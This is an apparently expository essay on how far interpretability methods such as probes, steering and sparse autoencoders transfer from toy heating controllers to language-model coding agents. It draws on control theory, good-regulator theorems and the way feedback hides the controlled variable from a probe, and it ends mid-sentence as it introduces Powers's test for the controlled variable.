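# Limits on transferring interpretability results from toy controllers to language-model agents

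## Set points, toy controllers and language-model agents

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. One hope is that this research will reveal what an AI system is pursuing. Such claims are hard to check on a large model because nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers therefore also study toy controllers, which are small networks trained to keep one known quantity near one known target. They can then compare a method's results with the quantity and target they chose.

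Suppose a small network controls a heater. It receives the room temperature and a target that a researcher sets between 15 and 25 °C, and it outputs the heating power needed to keep the room close to that target. The researcher fits a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the network's activations, and the probe recovers the target to within a tenth of a degree. She then wants to find out what a coding agent is aiming at. The agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits software until a job is done. How much her work on the heater helps depends on what the two systems have in common and on what she wants to carry over.

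### The feedback loop

Toy controllers and language-model agents share a loop, at least on the surface. *Living Control Systems* (Jones, Grice and Abramson, 2025) labels the parts of such a loop in a household thermostat. A sensor turns the room temperature into a signal, $p$. The homeowner sets the reference, $r$. A comparator takes the difference between them, the error $e$, which drives a heating or cooling unit whose output, $o$, changes the room temperature. Disturbances, $d$, are outside influences that also change the temperature, such as an open window, a hot oven or the weather.

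The room temperature is the controlled variable, which is the quantity a system acts to keep near a target value or within limits, despite disturbances. The target value is called the set point. The loop is closed, meaning the system's actions change what it observes next.

Carey, Mansell and Tai (2014), in *A biopsychosocial model based on negative feedback and control*, need only two equations for this, one for the inside of the system and one for the outside:

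$$e = r - p, \qquad cv = o + d$$

Here $cv$ is the controlled variable. Two links join the equations. The output is the error multiplied by an amplification constant, $o = Ge$, and $p$ follows $cv$ with some lag, which helps to keep the loop from oscillating. Once the loop has settled and $p = cv$, substitution gives

$$cv = \frac{Gr + d}{1 + G}, \qquad o = \frac{G(r - d)}{1 + G}$$

If $G$ is large, the controlled variable ends up close to $r$ almost regardless of the disturbance, and the output ends up close to $r - d$. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, derives the same two approximations from a slightly more general version. The output therefore changes by about as much as the disturbance, in the opposite direction, and no part of the loop has to predict the disturbance. Carey and colleagues use a car's cruise control to show why the output has to vary. A device that fixed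 the engine's output and ignored the speed would send the car slowly uphill and fast down the other side.

### Loops that set each other's targets

A person sets the target temperature of a thermostat. William Powers, a control engineer, proposed that in living things another control loop sets the target. His perceptual control theory arranges loops in a hierarchy, where the output of each loop is the reference value for the loop below. *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015) gives the example of a tennis player whose goal of winning the match sets targets for lower loops, such as keeping the ball in the court. In *The Take Control Course*, the goal of being successful leads to the goal of meeting deadlines at work, which leads to staying late. *How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* points out that engineers call this arrangement cascade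 control.

In some heating systems, an outer loop measures the room's temperature and sets a target for the boiler water, and an inner loop holds the water at that target. On a cold evening, the water's target might climb from 50 to 65 °C while the room's target stays at 20 °C. A researcher looking for the system's goal could find the water target, which is a real set point that the system maintains against disturbances, and still be wrong about what the heating is for. Loops at the same level can also conflict. Mansell and Carey describe a child whose goals of staying safe and exploring require different distances from a parent.

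One can use this vocabulary without accepting the psychological theory behind it. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Perceptual Control Theory*, Spiracular, Vladimir_Nesov and Ruby call the theory's validity unclear and object that it hardly narrows down what kinds of mind are possible. They also relay the complaint that it doesn't explain how a system stores information. That gap is a problem for interpretability because researchers use probes to look for stored information.

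### How a language-model agent works

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In his running example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, first assembles a prompt. The prompt is a list of text items, each with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that marks how much weight it should carry. The list starts with a system prompt, other standing instructions and definitions of the available tools, such as one that runs shell commands. A note on file permissions and the name of the current folder come next, followed by the user's request.

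Software converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model runs a forward pass over them. Each token becomes a vector, and each layer of the network adds something to that vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update for layer $l$, leaving out normalisation steps, as

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \mathrm{attn}(x^l) + \mathrm{ffn}\big(x^l + \mathrm{attn}(x^l)\big)$$

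The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward block transforms each position on its own. The running sum $x$ is the residual stream, which researchers often read from and write to. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass.

In the README example, the model outputs a tool call with a command to print the file. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt as text, and queries the model again. The old prompt is therefore an exact prefix of the new one. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user without making another call. Bolin's hypothetical user then replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the cycle restarts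 with a different standard for what counts as finished.

Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens per call, so the prompt cannot keep growing. When Codex nears this limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history, then continues with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Some agents also keep notes outside the window. Anthropic describes one that played Pokémon and recorded that its Pikachu had gained 8 levels "toward the target of 10". That note contains, in writing, a set point of 10 and a current reading of 8, which give an error of 2. A lead agent can also give parts of a high-level plan to sub-agents, so that text from one model call becomes the task of another.

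A language-model agent that works in a loop may not be a controller in the strict sense, because control means holding a quantity at a target while something pushes it away, not just reaching the target. A finished diagram, for example, mostly stays as it was drawn. Tests that start failing again after an edit are closer to the disturbance a thermostat has to correct when someone opens a window.

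### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity from another model's activations; a linear probe does this with a weighted sum. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the number of steps to the goal from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it navigated grid worlds. On activations recorded before the model had reasoned about its route, a linear probe was off by 3.40 steps on average and accounted for 42 per cent of the variance. A small nonlinear probe on activations recorded after the reasoning did best, with an average error of 2.67 steps. The number of steps to the goal corresponds to the error in a feedback loop with a set point of zero, so probes can already estimate a feedback-loop quantity from a language model's activations. However,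 this shows only a correlation and does not establish that the model uses the quantity to navigate.

In steering, the researcher goes further and adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs, then watches how behaviour changes. If she adds the direction that her probe associates with "two degrees warmer" and the room settles two degrees warmer, she has evidence that the heater network uses the quantity.

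Ablation removes some of the activations, for instance by setting them to zero or to their average, to test whether behaviour depends on them. Patching, a related technique, replaces them with activations from a run on a different input. Zhang and colleagues treat both as causal evidence, though each part tested typically needs its own forward pass.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. It typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. This is because of the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites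 an experiment in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features was inserted into GPT-4, after which the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

An ordinary probe works only if the researcher can name the quantity in advance and has examples labeled with its correct values. A sparse autoencoder requires neither, but the researcher still has to work out what its features mean afterwards.

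### Where the two systems differ

Carey and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simple example, a cruise control, which regulates one variable and takes its standard from outside. A person talking over lunch controls many variables at once (being heard, holding the others' attention, getting back to the office on time), using standards that come from within. The heater and the coding agent differ in both of these ways and in others.

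| | Toy heating controller | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variables | One | Several at once, such as passing tests and staying within permissions |
| Set point | Fixed for the length of a run | Shifts with context |
| Source of the target | An explicit input | Partly the prompt, partly whatever training left behind |
| Loops | One | Tasks within tasks, sometimes across several agents |
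| What it senses | A continuous reading | Text |

A probe's success is ambiguous when several variables are involved. If passing the tests and pleasing the user are correlated in the training examples, a probe for one may instead detect the other. This problem doesn't arise with the heater, which has only one variable.

When the set point shifts, the correct labels depend on when a researcher tests the agent. She needs different labels after the bike-shed remark than before it, and after compaction she also has to check whether the summary still includes the sentence that stated the target.

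The source of the target probably matters most. Researchers can train a probe only on a quantity that varies. The heater experiment works because the researcher can move the target between 15 and 25 °C and see whether the activations follow. If training had fixed the target at 20 °C, the probe would have had nothing to learn from. A researcher can also vary a target given in a prompt, but the probe may then recover the words of the instruction and provide little evidence about what the agent acts to bring about. If nobody wrote the target down, the researcher cannot vary it directly and has no labels, and she may not have thought of the right quantity.

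The boiler problem recurs when agents are nested. An agent that reruns one test until it passes has a real target, but the reason for that target is one level up, possibly in another agent's context. Text also doesn't supply the controlled variable as a number, as a thermometer does. A model reading a page of error messages has to construct any such quantity itself, and it might not construct the one the researcher has in mind.

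### Three things that might transfer

"The result transfers" can mean three things, which need different arguments: that a method is valid elsewhere, that a finding about how networks represent variables holds elsewhere, or that a method's failure will recur elsewhere.

The researcher knew the heater's target independently, so she could confirm that the probe recovered it, but this validates the probe on only one network of one kind. Sharkey and colleagues discuss model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, as a way to get the same sort of check on larger systems. To rely on the probe in the coding agent, the researcher has to argue that whatever made it work in the heater is also present there. Such arguments can easily fail, since even a change of training data can affect whether a method finds a concept. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which sparse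 autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had them.

A finding about how one network represents information may not hold for another. Suppose steering and ablation show that the heater network represents the reading and the target along separate directions and subtracts one from the other. A language model might or might not do the same with "tests passing" and "tests required", and even an excellent probe would not settle which. One small network trained on modular addition surprised researchers by using a Fourier transform, which they understood only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues see support for the view that some concepts correspond to directions in activation space, but the stronger claim that all concepts do is false for some models. The assumption that a good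 controller contains a representation of what it controls is also open to question, and the theorems on regulators are relevant to it.

A method's failure on a toy controller suggests it will fail on a language model only if the cause of the failure is also present in the larger model. A probe may miss the controlled variable because feedback has kept it nearly constant, a problem that can affect any closed loop that works well, including an agent's. A sparse autoencoder may produce nonsense on the heater network because a network with 64 units and only three quantities to track doesn't need superposition. That failure is a poor reason to give up on autoencoders in language models, where researchers use them because of superposition.

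## Whether a system must represent what it controls

A researcher who probes a controller usually assumes that it contains an internal model to find. If control were impossible without one, a failed search would mean that her method had missed it. Several theorems seem to support this assumption, but "model" means very different things in them, and it is easy to confuse three separate claims.

The network in the heating example might represent the controlled variable, so that its activations encode the current room temperature. It might represent the set point, the 20 or 23 °C at which it is holding the room. Or it might represent the dynamics of the environment, such as how much a burst of heating warms the room, how fast heat leaks out, and how an open window changes the temperature.

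A proportional controller, whose output is $o = G(r - p)$ for target $r$, reading $p$ and gain $G$, needs to represent very little of what it controls. Suppose a network takes in $r$ and $p$ and computes their difference in its first layer. A temperature reading of 18 with a target of 20 then produces the same later activations as a reading of 22 with a target of 24, so a probe on those layers can recover neither the reading nor the target. If training fixed the target at 20, the rule becomes $o = 20G - Gp$. With $G = 5$ the constant term is 100, and the number 20 need not appear anywhere in the network.

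The rule contains no dynamics either. Let $d$ be the temperature the room would settle at without heating. With $G = 99$ and a target of 20 °C, the loop equations give a room temperature of 19.9 °C when $d$ is 10 and 19.8 °C when $d$ is 0. The same rule works in both rooms, so nobody could tell from the rule which room it was in.

"World model" often refers to a model of an environment's dynamics, but usage varies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models, learned simulators, and models that jointly predict observations and actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define the term narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities with which each action moves the environment from one state to another. They distinguish this from a representation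 of the current state alone, such as the position of the pieces on a game board. A probe that recovers the room temperature has found a state representation, but this doesn't show whether the network could predict the temperature after ten more minutes of heating.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The best-known argument that control requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a system in which events $S$ occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with actions $R$, and the two together determine an outcome, $Z = \psi(R, S)$. The regulator's behaviour is a table of probabilities $p(R \mid S)$, one for each action given each event. It succeeds if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes,

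$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k),$$

which measures how spread out they are and equals zero when the outcome never varies.

Suppose the weather is cold or mild with equal probability, and the heater has a high and a low setting. High on a cold day and low on a mild day both give 20 °C. High on a mild day gives 25 °C, and low on a cold day gives 15 °C. One regulator always chooses low on mild days but chooses high on only three out of four cold days. The room is then at 20 °C on seven days out of eight and at 15 °C on the other, so the entropy of the room temperature is 0.54 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator does better by choosing high on every cold day, which brings the entropy to zero.

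Conant and Ashby's lemma generalises this step. In an optimal regulator, all the actions that can follow a given event must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore keep one of those actions for each event and drop the rest without any loss. This leaves a mapping $h: S \rightarrow R$ from events to actions. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is such a mapping.

In the example, the mapping has two entries, cold to high and mild to low, and those two entries are the whole "model". In Conant and Ashby's words, "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". The regulator doesn't have to store anything about heat loss or predict anything. Richens and colleagues point out that the mapping could assign the same action to every state, so the regulator might not even distinguish one event from another. The "every" in the title is also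 too strong, since Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

The proof does not use the set point. Entropy measures only spread, so a heater that held the room at 45 °C would score as well as one that held it at 20 °C.

### Why a thermostat falls outside the theorem

A regulator can map events to actions only if it can sense the events. Richard Kennaway, who has written about control systems for non-engineers, objects that an ordinary thermostat can't. It senses the outcome, the room temperature, but not events such as changes in the weather. It also works in a closed loop, whereas the theorem's usual diagram shows no feedback from the outcome to the regulator. Kennaway concludes that the theorem doesn't apply to any system that senses the variable it controls.

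Conant and Ashby considered this case, which they call error-controlled regulation. They claim that the theorem covers it, because the regulator still receives information about the disturbance through its effects, but they consider it inferior. A cow's brain has a centre that raises heat production after the blood has cooled, but they describe this as a reserve. Ordinarily, nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the cow responds before its blood temperature falls.

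Kennaway rejects fitting the thermostat into the theorem by cutting its loop into time steps, so that each temperature affects the next action and each action affects the next temperature, because a room thermostat has no time steps and the controller in the unrolled diagram still senses the outcome. Even with time steps, we would learn little from the theorem. The state at each step would include the temperature the thermostat has just read, and the theorem would then imply that the best action is a function of the state. But the thermostat was already built so that its action is a function of that reading.

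Kennaway claims more broadly that a control system can work without a model, without sensing disturbances and without making predictions. He defines a model as signals inside a system that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. The designer of a thermostat has to know that heating warms rooms, but the device only switches on below one temperature and off above another. He accepts that engineers can build controllers that contain models, and he thinks only experiments can settle whether a particular organism has one.

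His demonstration is a simulated six-legged robot run by 44 proportional controllers. People who see it walk around a hill to reach food tend to think that it planned the route, although it has no information about the terrain ahead. Purposeful behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a model of the dynamics. (Kennaway's separate result, that feedback can remove the correlations a probe relies on, concerns measurement.)

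### The internal model principle

Some controllers do have to carry information about their surroundings. A proportional heater with $G = 9$ and a target of 20 °C, in a room that would settle at 0 °C without heating, holds the room at 18 °C, two degrees short of the target. Engineers usually correct this with an integrator, a running total of past errors that drives the heater. The total grows while the room is too cold and stops growing when the error reaches zero, which holds the output at the level the room needs. In the notation of the loop equations, that output is 20 in this room and 10 in a room that would settle at 10 °C. A probe on the running total could therefore recover the outside conditions, even though the controller has no outdoor sensor.

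Under the internal model principle, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain something that can generate the same signals. A standard example is an integrator, which can generate a constant and so can cancel a constant disturbance. To cancel a daily temperature cycle, a linear controller would need a component that oscillates with a 24-hour period.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. The environment runs by itself, and the controller observes the plant, which is the thing it acts on (here the room). From any starting point, the combined system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, after which the controller's own changes no longer depend on what it observes. These assumptions imply that the controller models the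 combined system, including itself. To show that it models the environment alone, one must also assume that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the combined system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. They also point out that a controller working by error feedback in a noisy setting, with some margin around its target, has to keep reacting to what it observes. The principle would therefore probably not apply to a heater network trained in a noisy simulation.

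A "model" in this setting is a map that takes each state of the larger system to a state of the controller and preserves how both change over time. An engineer constructs this map from outside, and it is not a component of the controller.

The Bayesian reading uses the map in reverse, defining the controller's belief in each of its states as the set of all world states that correspond to that state. If the integrator is holding the output at 10 with a target of 20, the belief is that the room would settle at 10 °C without heating. Baltieri and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with Bayesian filtering, a procedure for tracking a hidden state as it changes. The filtering is very simple. States are either possible or impossible, with no probabilities, and observations never alter the belief because the controller is assumed to ignore its input once it is on target.

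### Beliefs that an observer can assign

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, manage without these stronger assumptions. Their agent has internal states $x$ and its environment has states $y$, and both change deterministically in discrete steps. An observer chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(x, y)$ that count as success, for instance all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then assigns the agent a belief for each of its states:

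$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off, and $R$ pairs "on" with room temperatures from 19.5 to 21 °C and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 21.5 °C. When the thermostat is on, an observer can then treat it as believing the room is between 19.5 and 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs defined this way always update consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, provided the agent is also allowed to forget things. They also prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it consistent beliefs under which its goal is always met.

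The theorem covers every good regulator in this framework, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the framework assigns it a single unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Most systems are somewhere between the two.

A probe can't rely on this kind of guarantee, because it also covers a doorstop, which has no varying internal state to read. The observer derives $\psi$ from which combinations of agent and environment persist, without finding a part of the agent that encodes the belief. One agent may also have several valid choices of $R$, each of which assigns different beliefs to the same internal states. The goal isn't unique either. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C also keeps it between 10 and 40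 °C, and the theorem holds with either range as the good set, so a researcher has to supply the set point and can't discover it from the theorem.

Virgo and colleagues hold that the beliefs and norms attributed to an agent belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns in the agent's behaviour that permit an interpretation are real.

### What a memory has to keep

Virgo's and Richens's groups both cite AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's criticism of the 1970 theorem. Wentworth asks when a regulator must build an internal model, and his answer depends on an information bottleneck. The regulator receives data $X$ about a hidden state $S$ but keeps only a summary $M$. It later receives further data $Y$, which determines the problem it has to solve, and then acts.

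Consider a controller that receives a weather forecast in the evening and must choose during the night whether to heat the pipes. If heating is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeds 50 per cent, the controller can store a single yes or no. But if the price of electricity is set during the night and can move that threshold anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, the controller has to store the probability itself, because forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent require different actions when the threshold is 35.

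Wentworth's theorem has two main conditions. For any two different posterior distributions over $S$, there must be at least one $Y$ for which the best action differs. And $M$ must contain no more information than optimal action requires. Then

$$M(X) = M(X') \iff P(S \mid X) = P(S \mid X')$$

so the memory and the posterior determine each other. If $S$ includes how leaky the house is, the memory has to cover that too.

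Unlike the earlier results, this theorem concerns something inside the regulator. However, training guarantees neither optimal action nor a minimal memory, so experiments on small trained agents are needed to test whether real networks track beliefs anyway. The theorem also doesn't specify how the posteriors are encoded. Any one-to-one relabelling of them satisfies it, and a linear probe might fail if the relabelling is sufficiently scrambled.

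### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derive knowledge of the dynamics from the variety of goals an agent can achieve. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then eventually another, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. A researcher can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

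$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate comes from offering the agent bets. Suppose a burst of heating at 19 °C brings the room to 20 °C with probability 0.7, which the researcher doesn't know. She gives the agent a goal with two ways to satisfy it: press the left button and then get at most $k$ successes in 100 bursts, or press the right button and then get more than $k$. A competent agent presses right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. It switches at around $k = 70$, so she can estimate the probability from the switch point without examining the network's internals.

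For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.75 at depth 2, which is too large to be useful. It falls to 0.11 at depth 51 and to 0.05 at depth 201. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, yet the average error was low and shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

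Myopic agents, which are optimal for goals they must meet immediately after their first action, are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. In this framework, an agent needs a model of the dynamics only when its goals take several steps.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic agents, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and reports an extension to partially observed environments. The limit of one half makes sense for bets like these, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options gets at least half the best possible chance of success without any information about the environment.

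Richens and colleagues recover the agent's world model from its policy (its choices across many goals), not from its activations. They say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A network working on one goal might never compute a transition probability such as 0.7 in any single forward pass, so a probe could miss a model that their procedure recovers. They also warn that evidence from interventions can be circular, because expecting behaviour to change consistently after an edit to the agent's world model already assumes that the agent has a causal one. Their method also requires the agent's goal to be known beforehand, whereas inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, requires the dynamics to be known.

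### Checking the conditions on both systems

The heating network and the coding agent meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Result | Heating network | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Fails, because it doesn't sense the weather | Fails, because it sees only part of the system and doesn't aim at minimal entropy |
| Internal model principle | Holds for a network with memory that settles exactly on target without noise | Fails, because new text keeps changing what it does |
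| Virgo and colleagues | Holds if the room stays in range, perhaps trivially | Holds only if an observer can name a set of states it never leaves |
| Wentworth's bottleneck | Needs no memory if the reading and target arrive at every step | Holds in part, since requests vary and the training data are gone |
| Richens and colleagues | Fails, because it accepts one temperature at a time | Holds in part, since it accepts varied goals with many steps |

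One heating rule works equally well in both rooms, which shows that the heater needs no model of the room's dynamics. A coding agent has a harder job because users can ask it to fix a bug, to fix it and then write tests, or to fix it if possible and otherwise report it. These requests resemble the composite goals in the theorem.

Language-model agents still fit the result's assumptions only loosely. An agent that deletes a file with no backup can't return to the earlier state, software updates change what commands do, and the agent sees only the files it opens. A benchmark score also can't replace $\delta$, which compares the agent with the best possible policy on every goal. The experiment with 20 states suggests that good average performance may be enough, but its environment was tiny.

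With those reservations, there is reason to expect agents that succeed at longer and more varied tasks to carry more information about dynamics. A capable coding agent should carry a good deal of information about which commands change which files and what breaks when a function changes. But the theorem's error bound can be too loose to show that an agent has learned about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, at depth 201 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that a certain command occasionally wipes a disk.

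Wentworth's result suggests that the weights are one place where such information should accumulate, because training has to compress a huge amount of text into them and users can later ask for almost anything. The bottleneck is weaker within a single run, because attention can look up text that is still in the context window, so the activations needn't store it. Compaction does create a bottleneck, since the summary has to serve whatever the user asks next, but a researcher can read the summary directly.

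None of these theorems gives a reason to expect a system to represent its set point. If training left a coding agent with a goal, the network need not represent that goal separately, just as the heater's set point of 20 can be stored only as part of the product $20G$. If a researcher finds the set point in the heater, no theorem here implies that the agent has a counterpart. If she finds no model of the dynamics in the heater, that is hardly evidence against one in the agent, because the heater could work without it.

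## How feedback hides the controlled variable from a probe

A probe can fail to detect the variable a network controls even when the network represents it. Training a probe requires examples in which the variable takes different values, and the better the controller works, the less the variable changes.

Take the heater again, with a gain of 99 and a target of 20 °C. Let $x$ be the room temperature, $u$ the warming that the heater provides, and $d$ the temperature at which the room would settle without heating. Then

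$$x = u + d, \qquad u = 99(20 - x)$$

and once the loop has settled,

$$x = 19.8 + \frac{d}{100}, \qquad u = 19.8 - 0.99d$$

If $d$ rises from −10 to +10, the heating falls from 29.7 to 9.9, but the room warms only from 19.7 to 19.9 °C.

### Training a probe on a steady room

Suppose the researcher records the network's activations while it controls the heater, with every value of $d$ in that range equally common, and fits a linear probe for the room temperature. A probe that ignored the activations and always output 19.8 °C would never be wrong by more than 0.1 °C, so a small average error is not evidence that the probe reads the temperature from the activations. She has to measure how much of the variance in temperature the probe explains, which is zero for a probe with constant output.

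Noise in the labels makes the temperature even harder for a probe to detect. If a researcher takes her labels from a thermometer whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, while the room's temperature has a standard deviation of only 0.058 °C, no probe can account for more than about 25 per cent of the variance in the labels, even if the network represents the temperature perfectly. If she disconnects the network from the heater and holds the heating constant, the room's temperature varies over a range of 20 degrees and that limit rises above 99.9 per cent, although the network itself has not changed.

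In settled data without noise, the room temperature $x$, the heating $u$ and the weather $d$ are exact linear functions of one another, with $x = 20 - u/99$ and $d = 100x - 1980$. A linear probe could therefore recover the weather, as it could from an integrator's running total, but its estimates would be wrong as soon as something else in the loop changed. If a blocked radiator halved the effect of the heating, the room would settle at about 19.6 °C when $d$ was zero, and the probe's estimate of $d$ would be −19.6.

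Records of behaviour can mislead in a similar way. The heating falls by 0.99 for each degree of milder weather, but that slope depends mostly on the room. Raising the controller's gain from 99 to 999 only changes the slope to 0.999, whereas the blocked radiator changes it to 1.96. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) calls mistaking such a slope for a property of the controller the behavioural illusion. He asked people to hold a cursor steady with a handle while an invisible random disturbance pushed the cursor up and down. When he inserted a nonlinear function between the handle and the cursor, most of them noticed no difference and controlled the cursor just as well. Their handle movements now followed the disturbance along a curve that was the inverse of the function he had inserted.

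### A set point that never changes

If the set point is always 20, a probe can predict it perfectly by outputting 20 for every input, even if the inputs are random numbers. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that the network's activations encode the set point.

The number 20 isn't even the only candidate, because the same rule has many equivalent forms:

$$u = 1980 - 99x = 99(20 - x) = 99 + 99(19 - x)$$

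The last form describes a heater with a set point of 19 and a standing output of 99, which is the heating it supplies when the error is zero. A heater with any other set point $r$ behaves identically in all weather if its standing output is $99(20 - r)$, so no observation of the room can tell these heaters apart.

Powers defines the reference value as the value the input takes when there is no net disturbance, which gives a single answer of 19.8 °C for this heater. That answer depends on what counts as no disturbance. The equations define it as a room that would settle at 0 °C without heating. If it were defined as a room that would settle at 10 °C, the reference value would be 19.9 °C. With a gain of 4, the two definitions would give 16 and 18 °C, so the choice matters more when control is weak.

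### Varying the set point between runs

Now let the researcher draw a new target $r$ between 15 and 25 °C for each run. The room settles at

$$x = 0.99r + \frac{d}{100}$$

and a probe for the target finally has something to learn. Unfortunately, the room temperature now follows the target almost exactly. A probe that picked up only the room temperature could still infer the target to within about a tenth of a degree. The researcher's original success with the heater, a probe that recovered the target this accurately, could therefore have come from activations that encode the thermometer reading.

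In a simulation from *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013), the target and the disturbance varied independently, and the correlation between the target and the controlled variable was 0.998.

A layer that passes on only the error loses most of the information about the target. In a settled room the error is $(r - d)/100$. With these ranges, a linear probe on the error could account for only 20 per cent of the variance in the target, even though the network uses the target throughout.

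To separate the target from the reading, the researcher can use data from just after the target changes, before the room temperature catches up. She can also break the loop and feed the network pairs that a settled room would never produce, such as a target of 24 with a reading of 18. Breaking the loop gives the probe much better data, but Kennaway warns that forcing a control system into an unusual state may not show how it works normally.

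### Causes that leave no correlation

So far the heater has used a proportional rule, under which the error and the output are perfectly correlated. The correlation disappears if the heater has an integrator, which changes its output at a rate proportional to the error:

$$\dot u = ke, \qquad e = r - x$$

The error is now the direct cause of every change in the heating. Consider a period of length $T$ over which the heating varies but ends at the level where it began. The error must average zero over that period, since its effects on the heating add up to nothing. If $\bar u$ is the average heating, the covariance between heating and error is

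$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (u-\bar u)\,e\,dt = \frac{1}{kT}\int_0^T (u-\bar u)\,\dot u\,dt = \frac{(u(T)-\bar u)^2-(u(0)-\bar u)^2}{2kT} = 0$$

The heating passes through each level on the way up, when the room is too cold, and again on the way down, when the room is too warm. The level of heating is therefore uncorrelated with the error. If the heating stays within limits but doesn't return exactly to its starting level, its covariance with the error still shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

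Kennaway simulated such a controller for 1,000 seconds with a fixed target and a smoothly varying disturbance. The output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable, the only quantity the controller sensed, and −0.999 with the disturbance. Powers found much the same in people. The handle's correlation was usually below 0.1 with the cursor and above 0.99 with the invisible disturbance.

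These numbers conflict with faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods that infer causes from observational data. Faithfulness means that two variables are uncorrelated, with or without conditioning on others, only if the structure of the causal graph requires it. In a control system, causal effects cancel because the controller opposes the disturbance, and they still cancel when the controller's parameters change. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, therefore doesn't apply. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem either. Kennaway examined a proposal for detecting such failures from the data and found that it could not work on his examples, because the data were faithful to a causal graph other than the real one.

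Something similar may occur in living cells. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) reports signs of feedback and several apparent violations of faithfulness in measurements of signalling proteins. If the protein Mek affects the protein Erk, as the consensus holds, one of these violations follows. The dataset also includes experimental interventions, so causal discovery may still be possible, though difficult.

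Kennaway writes about causal inference and doesn't discuss neural networks, but a linear probe relies on the same correlations. If one group of activations holds only the integrator's running total, a linear probe on a single time step can't recover the error that drives the integrator. A probe that receives two successive steps can, because the error is proportional to the change in the total. The steps have to be close together. Kennaway shows that if a randomly varying signal is sampled too rarely, even nonlinear measures fail to detect the relation between the signal and its rate of change.

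### The test for the controlled variable

A researcher who tries to set a controlled variable to a value of her choice must either overpower the controller or settle for adding one more disturbance. The second outcome is useful, because the controller's resistance is itself evidence. Powers's test for the controlled variable uses it as follows:

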